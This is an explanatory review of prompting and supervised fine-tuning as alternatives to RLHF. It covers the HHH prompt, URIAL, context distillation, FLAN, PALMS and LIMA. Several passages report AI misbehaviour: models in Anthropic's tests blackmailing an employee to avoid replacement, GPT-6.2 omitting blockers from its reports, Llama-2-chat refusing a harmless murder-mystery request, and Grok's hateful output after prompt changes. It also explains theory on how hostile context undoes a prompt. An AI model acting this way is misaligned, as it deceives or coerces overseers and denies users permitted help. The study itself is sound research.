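# Prompting and supervised fine-tuning as alternatives to reinforcement learning for aligning language models

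## How a base model becomes an assistant, and where reward enters

Large language models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude start out as base models, which are trained only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a vast body of text. This gives a base model a great deal of knowledge but no particular habit of answering people. Developers then change its behaviour in a further phase called post-training. The best-known post-training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the model writes answers, a second model scores them, and training adjusts the first model so that its answers score higher. RLHF is expensive and hard to control, and since at least 2021 researchers have asked how far two simpler methods can replace it. These are prompting, which places suitable text before the user's request, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains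 the model to reproduce good answers.

### What a base model does with a plain question

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with human feedback. When OpenAI asked GPT-3 to "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences", it wrote more requests of the same kind, to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a six-year-old. InstructGPT answered the request, beginning with "People went to the moon".

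GPT-3 was working normally. In ordinary text, a line like that often appears in a list of exercises and is most likely to be followed by another exercise. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) gives the same explanation for why base models respond to a question with more questions. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) lists four common failures: the model repeats the question, invents extra questions, adds background to the question, or answers incoherently or unhelpfully.

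A base model often still has the relevant knowledge. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. After the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model correctly supplies George W. Bush, but it then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order, a deadline in gambling law and calendar trivia about 2009, so a user would have to pick out the answer.

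How well a base model performs also depends on its pretraining data. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) describes phi-1.5, a base model that could follow simple instructions and chat a little without any fine-tuning. The paper tentatively attributes this to the exercises with answers in the synthetic textbooks that made up part of the model's training data. However, phi-1.5 usually kept generating text after it should have stopped. Some of what post-training seems to add may therefore already be in the pretraining data.

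### Helpful, honest and harmless

Assistants are usually judged by whether they are helpful, honest and harmless, the criteria for alignment that Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) set out in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. A helpful model makes a clear attempt at the task, concisely, and asks for details it lacks. An honest model gives accurate information with the right degree of confidence, so that it is correct 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence. It must also be honest about its own abilities, which takes more than imitating what a humble expert would say. A harmless model avoids offensive and discriminatory language, refuses to help with dangerous acts and takes care when giving consequential advice.

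These aims conflict when someone asks for help with something harmful. Askell and colleagues accept that the best behaviour will be a compromise, and they make whoever deploys the model responsible for defining the aims.

Helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness are hard to measure, and any alignment score depends on choices about how to assess and prioritize them. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) judged helpfulness mainly by their hired labelers' preferences. They could not observe what the model believed, so they assessed truthfulness instead of honesty by checking whether its statements about the world were correct. For harm, they first asked labelers whether an output was potentially harmful, but found this too speculative and switched to narrower checks, such as whether an answer denigrated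 a protected group. Labelers prioritized helpfulness when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation.

### From a prompt to a reward

The moon-landing request can serve for every method. Call the request $x$ and an answer $y$, with $y_t$ for its $t$-th token and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before that. A model with weights $\theta$ (the numbers that training adjusts) writes the answer with probability

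$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Prompting leaves the weights alone and puts a context $C$ in front of the request, so that the answer is a sample from a different distribution:

$$y \sim \pi_\theta(y \mid C, x).$$

Askell and colleagues write this as $P(X \mid C)$ in place of $P(X)$, where $X$ is any text. Someone has to write $C$, which might describe a helpful assistant or show a few other questions with good answers, none of which has to mention the moon. Two of the researchers wrote theirs ad hoc, as 14 fictional conversations totaling 4,600 words. The model picks up the pattern from the examples, which is called in-context learning, and an answer becomes the most likely continuation. The effect disappears without $C$, unless the developer has trained it into the weights by context distillation.

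For SFT a person writes the answer itself, perhaps three plain sentences about people flying to the moon in a rocket. The request and that answer together make a demonstration. Given a set $D$ of them, training minimises the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrated tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D} \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

This is the pretraining loss applied to different data. Lambert notes that developers also leave the request's tokens out of the sum, so that the model learns to write answers and not users' questions. A token that the model already gives probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while one it gives probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training therefore mostly corrects the model where it would have written something else. For GPT-3, this includes the first word, which is "Explain" in its output and "People"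 in the demonstration. Instruction tuning is SFT on many kinds of requests, so that the model learns to answer new kinds as well. A demonstration doesn't show which of its words mattered, or how much worse a slightly different answer would have been.

Comparing answers takes less work than writing one. The model writes two answers, and a person marks the better one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) observe in *Direct Preference Optimization* that such judgments are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. A single ranking can also produce many comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank four to nine answers per request, which yields 6 to 36 pairs.

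To turn choices into numbers, researchers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that each answer has a score $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of preferring $y_w$ to $y_l$ depends only on the difference:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give an even chance, a lead of one point 73%, a lead of two points 88%. A reward model $r_\phi$ is usually a language model with a new last layer that puts out a single number. It learns its scores from the preference data, the recorded comparisons $D_{\text{pref}}$, by minimising

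$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D_{\text{pref}}} \log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big).$$

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that training a reward model on preference comparisons is ordinary classification. They also warn that the Bradley-Terry assumption is not reasonable for preference data pooled from many raters, which is how developers collect it at scale.

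RLHF then puts the reward model to work. The language model writes fresh answers to the moon question, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the weights towards answers that scored well:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big(r_\phi(x,y)\big) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

$\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this stage, normally the SFT model. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the new model's answers, and it measures how far the new model has moved from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. An answer that has become 100 times as likely adds a penalty of $4.6\beta$. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops the model from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.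 A reward model lets training use answers that no person has read, so training can also go wrong without anyone noticing.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, gets rid of the separate reward model. It starts from the fact that the RLHF objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

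Each answer keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. With $\beta = 1$, one extra point is worth a factor of 2.7 over a rival answer; with $\beta = 0.1$, about 22,000. The term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one, and computing it would mean summing over every possible answer. But if one solves the equation for the score,

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

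and puts the result into the Bradley-Terry formula, which contains only a difference of scores for the same request, $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains of the score depends only on the language model's own probabilities:

$$s_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big).$$

An answer scores high if the model in training finds it likelier than the reference model does. The DPO loss is the reward model's loss with this score in place of $r_\phi$:

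$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D_{\text{pref}}} \log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big).$$

With DPO, the model does not have to generate any text during training. Each step raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, most strongly for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. Because only the gap between the two matters, both probabilities can fall. Lambert reports that they often do in practice, the rejected answer's more than the preferred one's, and that it is not clear what the model becomes more likely to write instead. Swamy and colleagues proved that RLHF and DPO reach the same solution under ideal conditions, including perfect optimisation and a reward model that can express exactly the same preferences as the language model. If one method works better in practice, at least one of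 the ideal conditions must not hold.

Rejection sampling is another, simpler way to use a reward model. The language model writes several answers to each request, the reward model ranks them, and the developer runs ordinary SFT on the best ones. Lambert describes the method as widely used and poorly documented.

### Two questions that sort the methods

Put side by side, the updates for SFT and for reinforcement learning look surprisingly alike. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, write them out, and up to sign they are

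$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\; r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning both train a model by making answers more likely. SFT uses answers from a data set and weights them equally, whereas reinforcement learning uses answers the model has just written and weights each one by a score. Any method can therefore be classified by whether it uses judgments of quality and whether the model trains on its own outputs.

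Training data are on-policy if the model being trained has just written them, and off-policy if they come from elsewhere. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares training on each kind to a way of learning chess. Off-policy training is like watching a grandmaster, who makes excellent moves in positions a novice will rarely reach. On-policy reinforcement learning is like playing games without a coach and finding out only who won.

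| Method | Judgments of quality? | Trains on its own outputs? | Reinforcement learning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | No | No training | No |
| SFT on demonstrations | No | No | No |
| SFT on filtered answers | Yes, to pick the answers | Yes, written in batches beforehand | No |
| DPO | Yes, as pairs | Sometimes; the pairs are fixed in advance | No |
| RLHF | Yes, through a reward model | Yes, fresh ones throughout | Yes |

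The answer pairs used in DPO can come from different models. In the original recipe, the starting model writes both answers in each pair. For Olmo 3, an open model from 2025, a large Qwen 3 model wrote the preferred answers and a very small one wrote the rejected answers, according to Lambert.

The table also distinguishes avoiding reinforcement learning from avoiding judgments about which answer is better. DPO and SFT on filtered answers avoid only the first, since a person or model still has to judge the answers. So if DPO matches RLHF on a test, that isn't evidence that SFT on demonstrations alone would too. Even SFT, marked "no" in the table, can involve such judgments, as when Ouyang and colleagues used their reward model's scores to choose which version of their SFT model to keep.

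### Why the dispute is about contributions

Developers seldom have to pick a single method. Models with RLHF always go through instruction tuning first, Lambert writes, and recent recipes alternate more freely. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model of 2025, began with SFT on more than 100,000 worked solutions, went through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, returned to SFT on about 800,000 examples, many of them filtered from its own output, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning. Several recipes of 2026 train a set of specialist models with SFT and reinforcement learning and then merge them by on-policy distillation, in which one student model writes answers and the specialists grade them token by token. Kimi K3 used nine such specialists. When a model with a history like that behaves well, its good behaviour could come from any of the stages, or from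 pretraining. What people disagree about is how much each one contributes, and five views have shaped the argument:

- A good prompt is enough, because the base model can already behave as an assistant in the right context.
- A few good demonstrations are enough, because pretraining has supplied the knowledge and ability and only the style of answering remains to be set.
- Demonstrations must teach reasons, because a model that has seen only correct behaviour may not carry it over to situations unlike the examples.
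- Comparisons carry what demonstrations cannot, because people can recognise better answers than they can write, and a rejected answer shows the model what to avoid.
- A model must learn from its own outputs, because other people's answers seldom contain the mistakes it makes itself.

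## The view that a good prompt is enough

A base model has learned from much text in which one person helps another. If it can already write helpful answers, a suitable prompt should make them likely, without anyone having to collect comparisons, train a reward model or change the model's weights. In its first large test, this approach worked better than the researchers had expected.

### Fourteen invented conversations

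Askell and colleagues ran that test in 2021 with 14 conversations they called the HHH prompt, after "helpful, honest and harmless". jareddk's *HHH Prompt used for instilling helpful, honest behavior in language models*, a file on GitHub, contains the text. It opens with a description of an assistant that is "emotionally aware, and humble-but-knowledgeable", followed by conversations about salt in pasta water, a physics abstract, a Python problem and a friend's parenting. In another, a user asks about the 1996 election in Bangladesh, and the assistant recommends looking it up because its memory is "a bit hazy". When it learns that the user has no internet access, it gives a result and asks the user to double-check. The assistant never refuses a dangerous request or resists manipulation in the prompt.

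The researchers put this text in front of base models with between about 10 million and 52 billion parameters. They had written some 200 test items, about 50 each for helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and a mixed category. Each item pairs a request with a better and a worse answer, and the model passes if it favours the better one. The answers varied greatly in length, and longer text tends to be less probable, so they scored an answer $a$ to a request $q$ by how much the request raises its probability:

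$$I(a,q) = \log \frac{P(a\mid q)}{P(a)}.$$

The prompt improved the scores, especially for larger models. Harmlessness improved too, although no conversation in the prompt demonstrates it. This is the best evidence for the view, because the models had apparently inferred a character from the examples and applied it to requests the examples didn't cover.

The prompt also appeared to reduce toxic language. Models continued 1,000 sentence openings, half of them toxic, and an automatic detector scored what they wrote. Larger models wrote more toxic text without the prompt, but less with it. However, only the prompted models were also asked directly to complete the sentence with "something non-toxic", so the whole difference can't be attributed to the 14 conversations. The coding tests have a similar flaw. With the prompt, models with 13 and 52 billion parameters solved more programming problems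 and smaller models solved fewer, but the prompted version of each problem also included an assistant's assurance that it had tested the function. The safer conclusion is that the prompt did large models little harm, although it slightly lowered the scores of models of every size on Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage.

Askell and colleagues acknowledged that their models made things up in conversation, even though honesty was the models' best category on the test items the researchers had written. With the prompt, larger models did better than smaller ones on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, but the researchers called this a pyrrhic victory because it was mostly due to the prompt making the smaller models worse.

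Their deeper concern was that a prompt may only teach a model to imitate some blend of what it has read, which need not make it honest about its own abilities, such as whether it can book a flight. In the Bangladesh conversation, for example, the writers decided that the assistant's memory should be hazy. A model can learn from this that assistants sometimes admit to a poor memory, but not which facts it remembers poorly itself.

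### Training the prompt into the weights

A prompt of 4,600 words takes up room in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can process at once, and adds computation to every request. Fine-tuning the model on the prompt would avoid both problems, but it has a different effect from prompting. Askell and colleagues illustrate the difference with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with this list in its context gives a very high probability to 64 as the next number. A model fine-tuned on the list and given an empty context does not. It has learned that such lists are common, and it will continue one with high confidence if the beginning is already in its context.

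Prompting with $C$ gives $P(X\mid C)$, whereas fine-tuning on $C$ moves $P(X)$ towards the distribution that $C$ came from. Fine-tuning on the HHH prompt would therefore make a model more likely to write conversations about pasta water, when the developer wanted the text a model writes after reading such conversations.

Context distillation gets the second result without the prompt. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CD}}(\theta) = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(X\mid C)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(X)\big),$$

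where $\pi_0$ is the original model, $C$ stays fixed and $X$ is text from a large corpus. The comparison runs token by token:

$$\mathbb{E}_{X}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid C, X_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid X_{<t})\big).$$

Context distillation trains a model that doesn't see the prompt to match, at every position, the predictions of a model that does. The model therefore learns from a whole set of probabilities at each position, rather than from the single demonstrated token used in ordinary SFT. The researchers had the 52-billion-parameter model read the HHH prompt followed by either ordinary pretraining text or questions and answers from Stack Exchange. At each position they stored the probabilities of its 50 most likely next tokens, combined the rest into one category, and trained models of every size on the result. The smaller models therefore learned from a larger model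 as well as from a prompt.

The distilled models did about as well as the prompted ones on many of the tests, though people who chatted with both preferred the prompted version about 53% of the time. Their advantage over models fine-tuned on the prompt shrank a good deal when the researchers gave each model two sample conversations before the test. Context distillation makes a prompt's effect permanent and takes little compute to run, but it trains the model to reproduce only the behaviour the prompt could bring out.

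### Three examples in the right style

By 2023 base models were much stronger. Lin and colleagues had found that base and tuned models mostly predict the same next token, and they tried a far shorter prompt. Their method, URIAL, uses a prompt of 1,011 tokens, or 671 words. It starts with general rules, adapted from the system prompt of Llama-2-chat, under which the assistant should be helpful, honest and safe and may decline controversial requests. Three fixed example questions with answers follow. The user's request comes last, in the same format, and the base model continues from there. Because the text before the request never changes, a server can process it once and reuse the result.

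The researchers put most of their effort into the style of the three answers. They had noticed that people often disliked a base model's replies even when the facts were right, and preferred the more polished style of ChatGPT and GPT-4. So each URIAL answer greets the user and addresses the question, lists points with a short explanation of each where that suits the topic, and closes with a friendly summary. One question is about renewable energy and another is about interrogating a suspect lawfully. The last asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money, and the answer demonstrates a refusal, which the HHH prompt lacks: it declines, sympathises and suggests what to do instead.

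The test used 1,000 requests from existing data sets. GPT-4 scored the answers to 800 ordinary requests from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT scored the answers to 200 malicious ones on safety. Mistral-7B with URIAL averaged 4.63, against 4.44 for the version its makers tuned with SFT. Llama-2-70B with URIAL averaged 4.74, against 4.67 for its RLHF version, but the smaller Llama-2-7B averaged 4.33 with URIAL, against 4.47 with RLHF. The style of the examples in the prompt mattered a great deal. Llama-2-7B scored only 3.18 with plainly written examples, and 3.72 with the examples most similar to the request from a collection of 800,000.

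These scores probably overstate URIAL's quality somewhat, since its examples imitate GPT-4's manner and GPT-4 was the judge. When people compared 100 pairs of answers, they called 71% of the Mistral pairs ties, preferred URIAL in 20% and preferred the tuned model in 9%. The result for Llama-2-70B was similar. A prompt therefore seems able to match the tuned models of 2023 on such requests, but the evidence that it beat them is weaker. Part of URIAL's advantage came from faults in its competitors. For example, Llama-2-70B-chat refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery on the grounds that murder mysteries may cause discomfort, while the same base model with URIAL offered ten twists. Lin and colleagues did not recommend replacing SFT or RLHF everywhere, and expected that coding, mathematics and interactive agents might still need tuning.

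### What happened with stronger models

If good pretraining makes tuning unnecessary, the gap between prompted and tuned models should stay closed as base models improve. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, found that the gap reopened. They used MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations, each with a request and a follow-up, in which GPT-4 scores each answer out of 10.

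| Base model | With URIAL | Official tuned version | Second turn, URIAL | Second turn, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.11 | 7.20 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 6.67 | 6.85 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 7.71 | 8.52 | 7.14 | 8.25 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.75 | 7.86 | 4.65 | 7.42 |
| Llama-3-70B | 6.40 | 8.74 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 6.50 | 8.99 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

Both near ties involve models from the original URIAL study. Llama-3-70B is a better base model than Llama-2-70B, yet it scored lower with URIAL, while its tuned version scored a point and a half higher than Llama-2-70B's. The tuned versions had gone through their makers' full post-training process, often including preference training, so the table doesn't show how much of the difference SFT alone would make up.

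Much of the loss occurs on the follow-up question. Llama-3-70B with URIAL trailed the tuned version by 1.25 points on the first turn (7.71 against 8.96) and by 3.42 on the second. Each of the three URIAL examples has one question and one answer, and Zhao and colleagues suspected that the models were copying this format as well. Turning the examples into two-turn conversations raised the second-turn score of Llama-3.1-8B from 5.31 to 6.44, still well below the tuned version's 7.73. The same change barely helped Mistral-7B-v0.2.

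Part of URIAL's success came from the settings used to choose each token. Temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the model always picks the most likely token, and URIAL used zero with a penalty on repetition. With the same settings and no examples, the base model Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn, against 7.00 with URIAL, so most of its ability to answer came from careful decoding. The base model did worse at higher temperatures, while the tuned model scored about the same under every setting. Fine-tuning seems to remove poor continuations that a base model might still produce, so random sampling does less harm.

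Zhao and colleagues also tested which parts of the prompt mattered. Removing the written rules made no clear difference to the scores, so the prompt's effect came from the examples. The answers alone, without their questions, helped almost as much as the full examples. But with six examples in the prompt, moving every answer to the wrong question cut the first-turn score of Llama-3.1-8B from 7.81 to 2.13, close to the minimum of 1.

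Long context windows leave room for many more examples, but first-turn scores stopped rising after 10 to 30 good ones, and Llama-3.1-8B got slightly worse with more than 100. Choosing examples carefully worked better than adding them in bulk. The researchers tried 100 candidates as a fourth example and kept the best, which raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 6.95 to 7.61. Two more rounds of search added only 0.20, and the tuned version scored 8.27. The researchers had also picked the examples by their effect on MT-Bench, the same benchmark used for these scores, and the gains on a second benchmark were less consistent.

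A fairer comparison gives prompting and fine-tuning the same examples. With up to about 50 examples, the two methods performed almost equally well on the first turn for Mistral-7B-v0.2. For Llama-3.1-8B, prompting was better with 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 to match the best prompt. For someone with only a few dozen good examples, putting them in the prompt therefore works at least about as well as fine-tuning on single questions. Fine-tuning on single-turn examples also improved answers to follow-up questions, which the examples did not contain, while putting the same examples in the prompt made those answers worse than the base model's.

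### Other text can undo a prompt

All these tests measure what a prompt does when nothing else in the context works against it. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, asked what happens when something does. They treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text, one badly behaved and one well behaved:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+ .$$

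The weight $\alpha$ is the share of the badly behaved part, $P_-$, before any context is given. Every sentence has a score between $-1$ and $+1$ for the behaviour in question, and the average score of $P_-$ is at most some negative number $\gamma$ whatever the context. Text in the context changes the effective weights of the two parts. In this account, a good prompt works by increasing the effective weight of $P_+$ without removing $P_-$.

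The main theorem applies when the two parts are different enough, with $\beta$ a lower bound on the KL divergence between them per sentence. For any $\alpha$ above zero and any small $\epsilon$, there is then some text after which the model's average score falls below $\gamma + \epsilon$, and the number of sentences this takes is

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\Big).$$

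The rarity of the behaviour enters only through a logarithm. Making it a thousand times rarer adds $6.9/\beta$ sentences. A second theorem covers a model with a protective prompt $s_0$ in front. Under some further assumptions, the required length grows by about

$$\frac{\beta'}{\beta}\,|s_0|,$$

plus a smaller term that depends on the square root of $|s_0|$. Here $|s_0|$ is the length of the prompt in sentences and $\beta'$ is an upper bound on the same divergence. A prompt twice as long gives roughly twice the extra protection, but the protection always remains finite.

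How far this applies to real models depends on the mixture assumption. One can write any distribution as a mixture, but the theorems need parts that are clearly distinct, and a bad part that stays bad in every context. Wolf and colleagues leave it to future work to determine whether language models divide this way. They also note that a limit on input length could in theory protect a model. The result holds for any method that leaves $\alpha$ above zero, and the paper is mainly about models that have already had alignment training, so it doesn't favor RLHF over prompting. If the assumptions hold, a prompt cannot guarantee good behavior, because the text that follows it influences the model in the same way. That text need not come from an attacker and can be a web page, a long email thread or a stranger's post.

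### Prompts on models that already have training

Commercial assistants combine training with a system prompt, a text that the company or an outside developer places before the conversation and that users often never see. Such a text has no special standing for a base model, which fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that URIAL's written rules hardly mattered. Post-training changes this, because the chat format marks who wrote each passage and companies train their models to follow the higher-ranking instruction when two conflict. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, ranks OpenAI's own rules above the developer's instructions and the developer's above the user's. By default, models should treat text from a web page or a tool only as information. Models have to learn this ranking in training, so how reliably they follow a system prompt depends on that training.

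Anthropic's 2025 agentic misalignment tests gave an idea of how reliable prompting was. Models worked as email agents in a fictional company and had an opportunity to blackmail an employee who was about to replace them. The researchers then added explicit prohibitions to the instructions, including ones against endangering human safety and using personal information as leverage. Blackmail became much less common but didn't stop, which suggests that the models didn't always put their instructions first.

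A prompt can also do harm that is not apparent from its wording. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI's explanation, reproduced in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update on the night of July 7 had brought back old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. xAI ran experiments to find the lines responsible and blamed three. The first described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", the second instructed it to reflect a post's tone and context in its reply, and the third instructed it to answer like a human and "keep it engaging". According to xAI, these lines led Grok to "ignore its core values in certain circumstances" and to go along with whatever earlier posts in the thread had expressed, including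 hate speech.

Two of the three lines could appear in the brief for any social media account, and none mentions Jews, Nazis or extremism. xAI's engineers could read the whole prompt and still had to experiment to find out what it did. As in Wolf and colleagues' model, hostile posts made the output more hostile, but here the system prompt added to their effect. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* notes that the company blamed the prompt and not the underlying language model. That explanation is more convenient for xAI, and it leaves open whether a model with firmer training would have reacted so badly to the same lines.

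xAI fixed the problem as quickly as it had arisen, by taking the instructions out, rebuilding the surrounding code and publishing the new system prompt. Within days it changed the prompt again to address two more faults, which the software developer Willison (2025) recorded on his blog. Grok 4 searched the internet when asked for its surname and found the MechaHitler meme, and when asked for its opinion, it searched for what xAI or Musk had said. xAI added, among other things, an instruction that responses must come from Grok's "independent analysis", and posted the changes publicly so that anyone could compare the old and new text. Edits to a model's weights are harder to inspect or reverse. But the ease of editing a prompt is a risk when the wrong person does it. Earlier in 2025 Grok had begun to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa, and according to Platformer's *Great Replacement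 Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, xAI essentially confirmed that someone had changed Grok's system prompt.

OpenAI reported a more successful use of prompting in November 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the two new models failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did in two tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the problem in a section on "blocker deception". OpenAI substantially reduced the omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent. A prompt suits this problem because the models could already report obstacles, and often did, so the instructions only had to make them do it more often. The change also takes only a few lines of text, which OpenAI can remove once a later model no longer needs them. But developers who run GPT-6.2 in other software have to write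 similar instructions or accept the omissions.

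## The view that a few good demonstrations are enough

A prompt has to fit in the context window, and later text can counteract it. Supervised fine-tuning instead trains the model's weights on demonstrations, but a developer then has to work out how many are needed. In 2021, researchers fine-tuned some models on dozens of public datasets and others on only 80 hand-written answers. By 2023, one group had concluded that a thousand good examples could compete with RLHF, because the model had already learned nearly everything it needed during pretraining.

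### From sixty datasets to eighty answers

Instruction tuning began with existing datasets for tasks such as translation and sentiment analysis. Wei et al. (2022), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, rephrased more than 60 of these datasets as instructions, such as "Is the sentiment of this movie review positive or negative?" They fine-tuned a base model with 137 billion parameters on the mixture and called the result FLAN. To test whether FLAN could do types of task it hadn't been trained on, they grouped the datasets by type of task, left one group out of training and tested the model on that group. FLAN did much better than its base model. With no examples in the prompt, it also beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets.

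T0, described by Sanh et al. (2022) in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, came from the same idea and often beat models 16 times its size on tasks it had not seen. Variety helped both models, with FLAN's success depending on the number of datasets and T0's on the range of prompt phrasings. But most of these datasets came from research benchmarks, where the right answer may be a single label such as "positive", and few people want an assistant that answers that way. *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* (2023) notes that FLAN and T0 behave very differently from models such as InstructGPT, which were trained on varied requests like those users make.

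Solaiman and Dennison (2021), in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, used only 80 questions and answers. They chose eight sensitive categories and wrote down the position GPT-3 should take on each, guided by US and international human rights law. Seventy of the questions were about general topics such as history, science and housing policy. The other ten covered categories in which GPT-3 had done badly. A professional writer wrote the answers, which were 40 to 340 words long. The answer to "My spouse hit me. How do I cover the scar?" addresses the danger instead of the scar and gives the number of a domestic violence hotline.

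Solaiman and Dennison fine-tuned GPT-3 models of several sizes on this set, and trained control models on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia. Human raters, not knowing which model wrote each answer, scored answers from 1 to 5 on how well they matched the intended position. The tuned models scored higher in every category, and the largest models gained most. The average rose from 3.04 to 4.23 for questions about relationships, but only from 3.26 to 3.47 for terrorism. An automatic detector also found less toxic language in the tuned models' output than in the original models', with the control models in between. On most tests of ability, the largest model stayed within 1% of its earlier score.

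The training also replaced some biases with new ones. In the largest model's completions of sentences about Muslims, the most common descriptive word changed from "Brotherhood" to "Heterosexual". The quality of the writing in the training examples also mattered. In a first attempt, one of the researchers wrote the examples herself, and the model's answers were no better than her samples. The largest model needed only about 60 examples to pick up the punctuation, the length of the answers and the habit of answering the question. All three concern form, which fits the theory that came two years later.

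### The thousand examples of LIMA

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued against large-scale post-training. They fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta, on 1,000 examples, without a reward model or reinforcement learning.

| Source | Examples | Average answer, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 |
| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 530 |
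| wikiHow | 200 | 1,811 |
| Stories and poems from Reddit | 150 | 274 |
| Super-Natural Instructions, a collection of language tasks | 50 | 92 |
| Written by the researchers | 200 | 334 |

The wikiHow articles are long and make up nearly half of the text. Zhou and colleagues wanted varied requests and answers in a uniform style. They took highly rated questions and their top answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, requiring each answer to have a score of at least 10. They dropped answers that were very short or very long, used the first person or referred to other answers. They picked the Reddit examples by hand because the most popular replies there are often jokes. In the 200 answers they wrote themselves, they usually acknowledged the question before answering it.

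Training ran for up to 15 passes over the data. Developers ordinarily stop when the model's predictions on held-out text start to get worse, but here the answers kept improving after that point. The researchers therefore compared by hand the versions saved between the fifth and tenth passes, using 50 further requests, and kept the best.

LIMA used no preference training, but it still relied on judgments of quality. Stack Exchange users had voted on the answers, and the researchers had selected among the Reddit posts and chosen the final model by reading its outputs. LIMA tests whether such judgments can be used only to choose the data and the stopping point, so that training itself needs no score.

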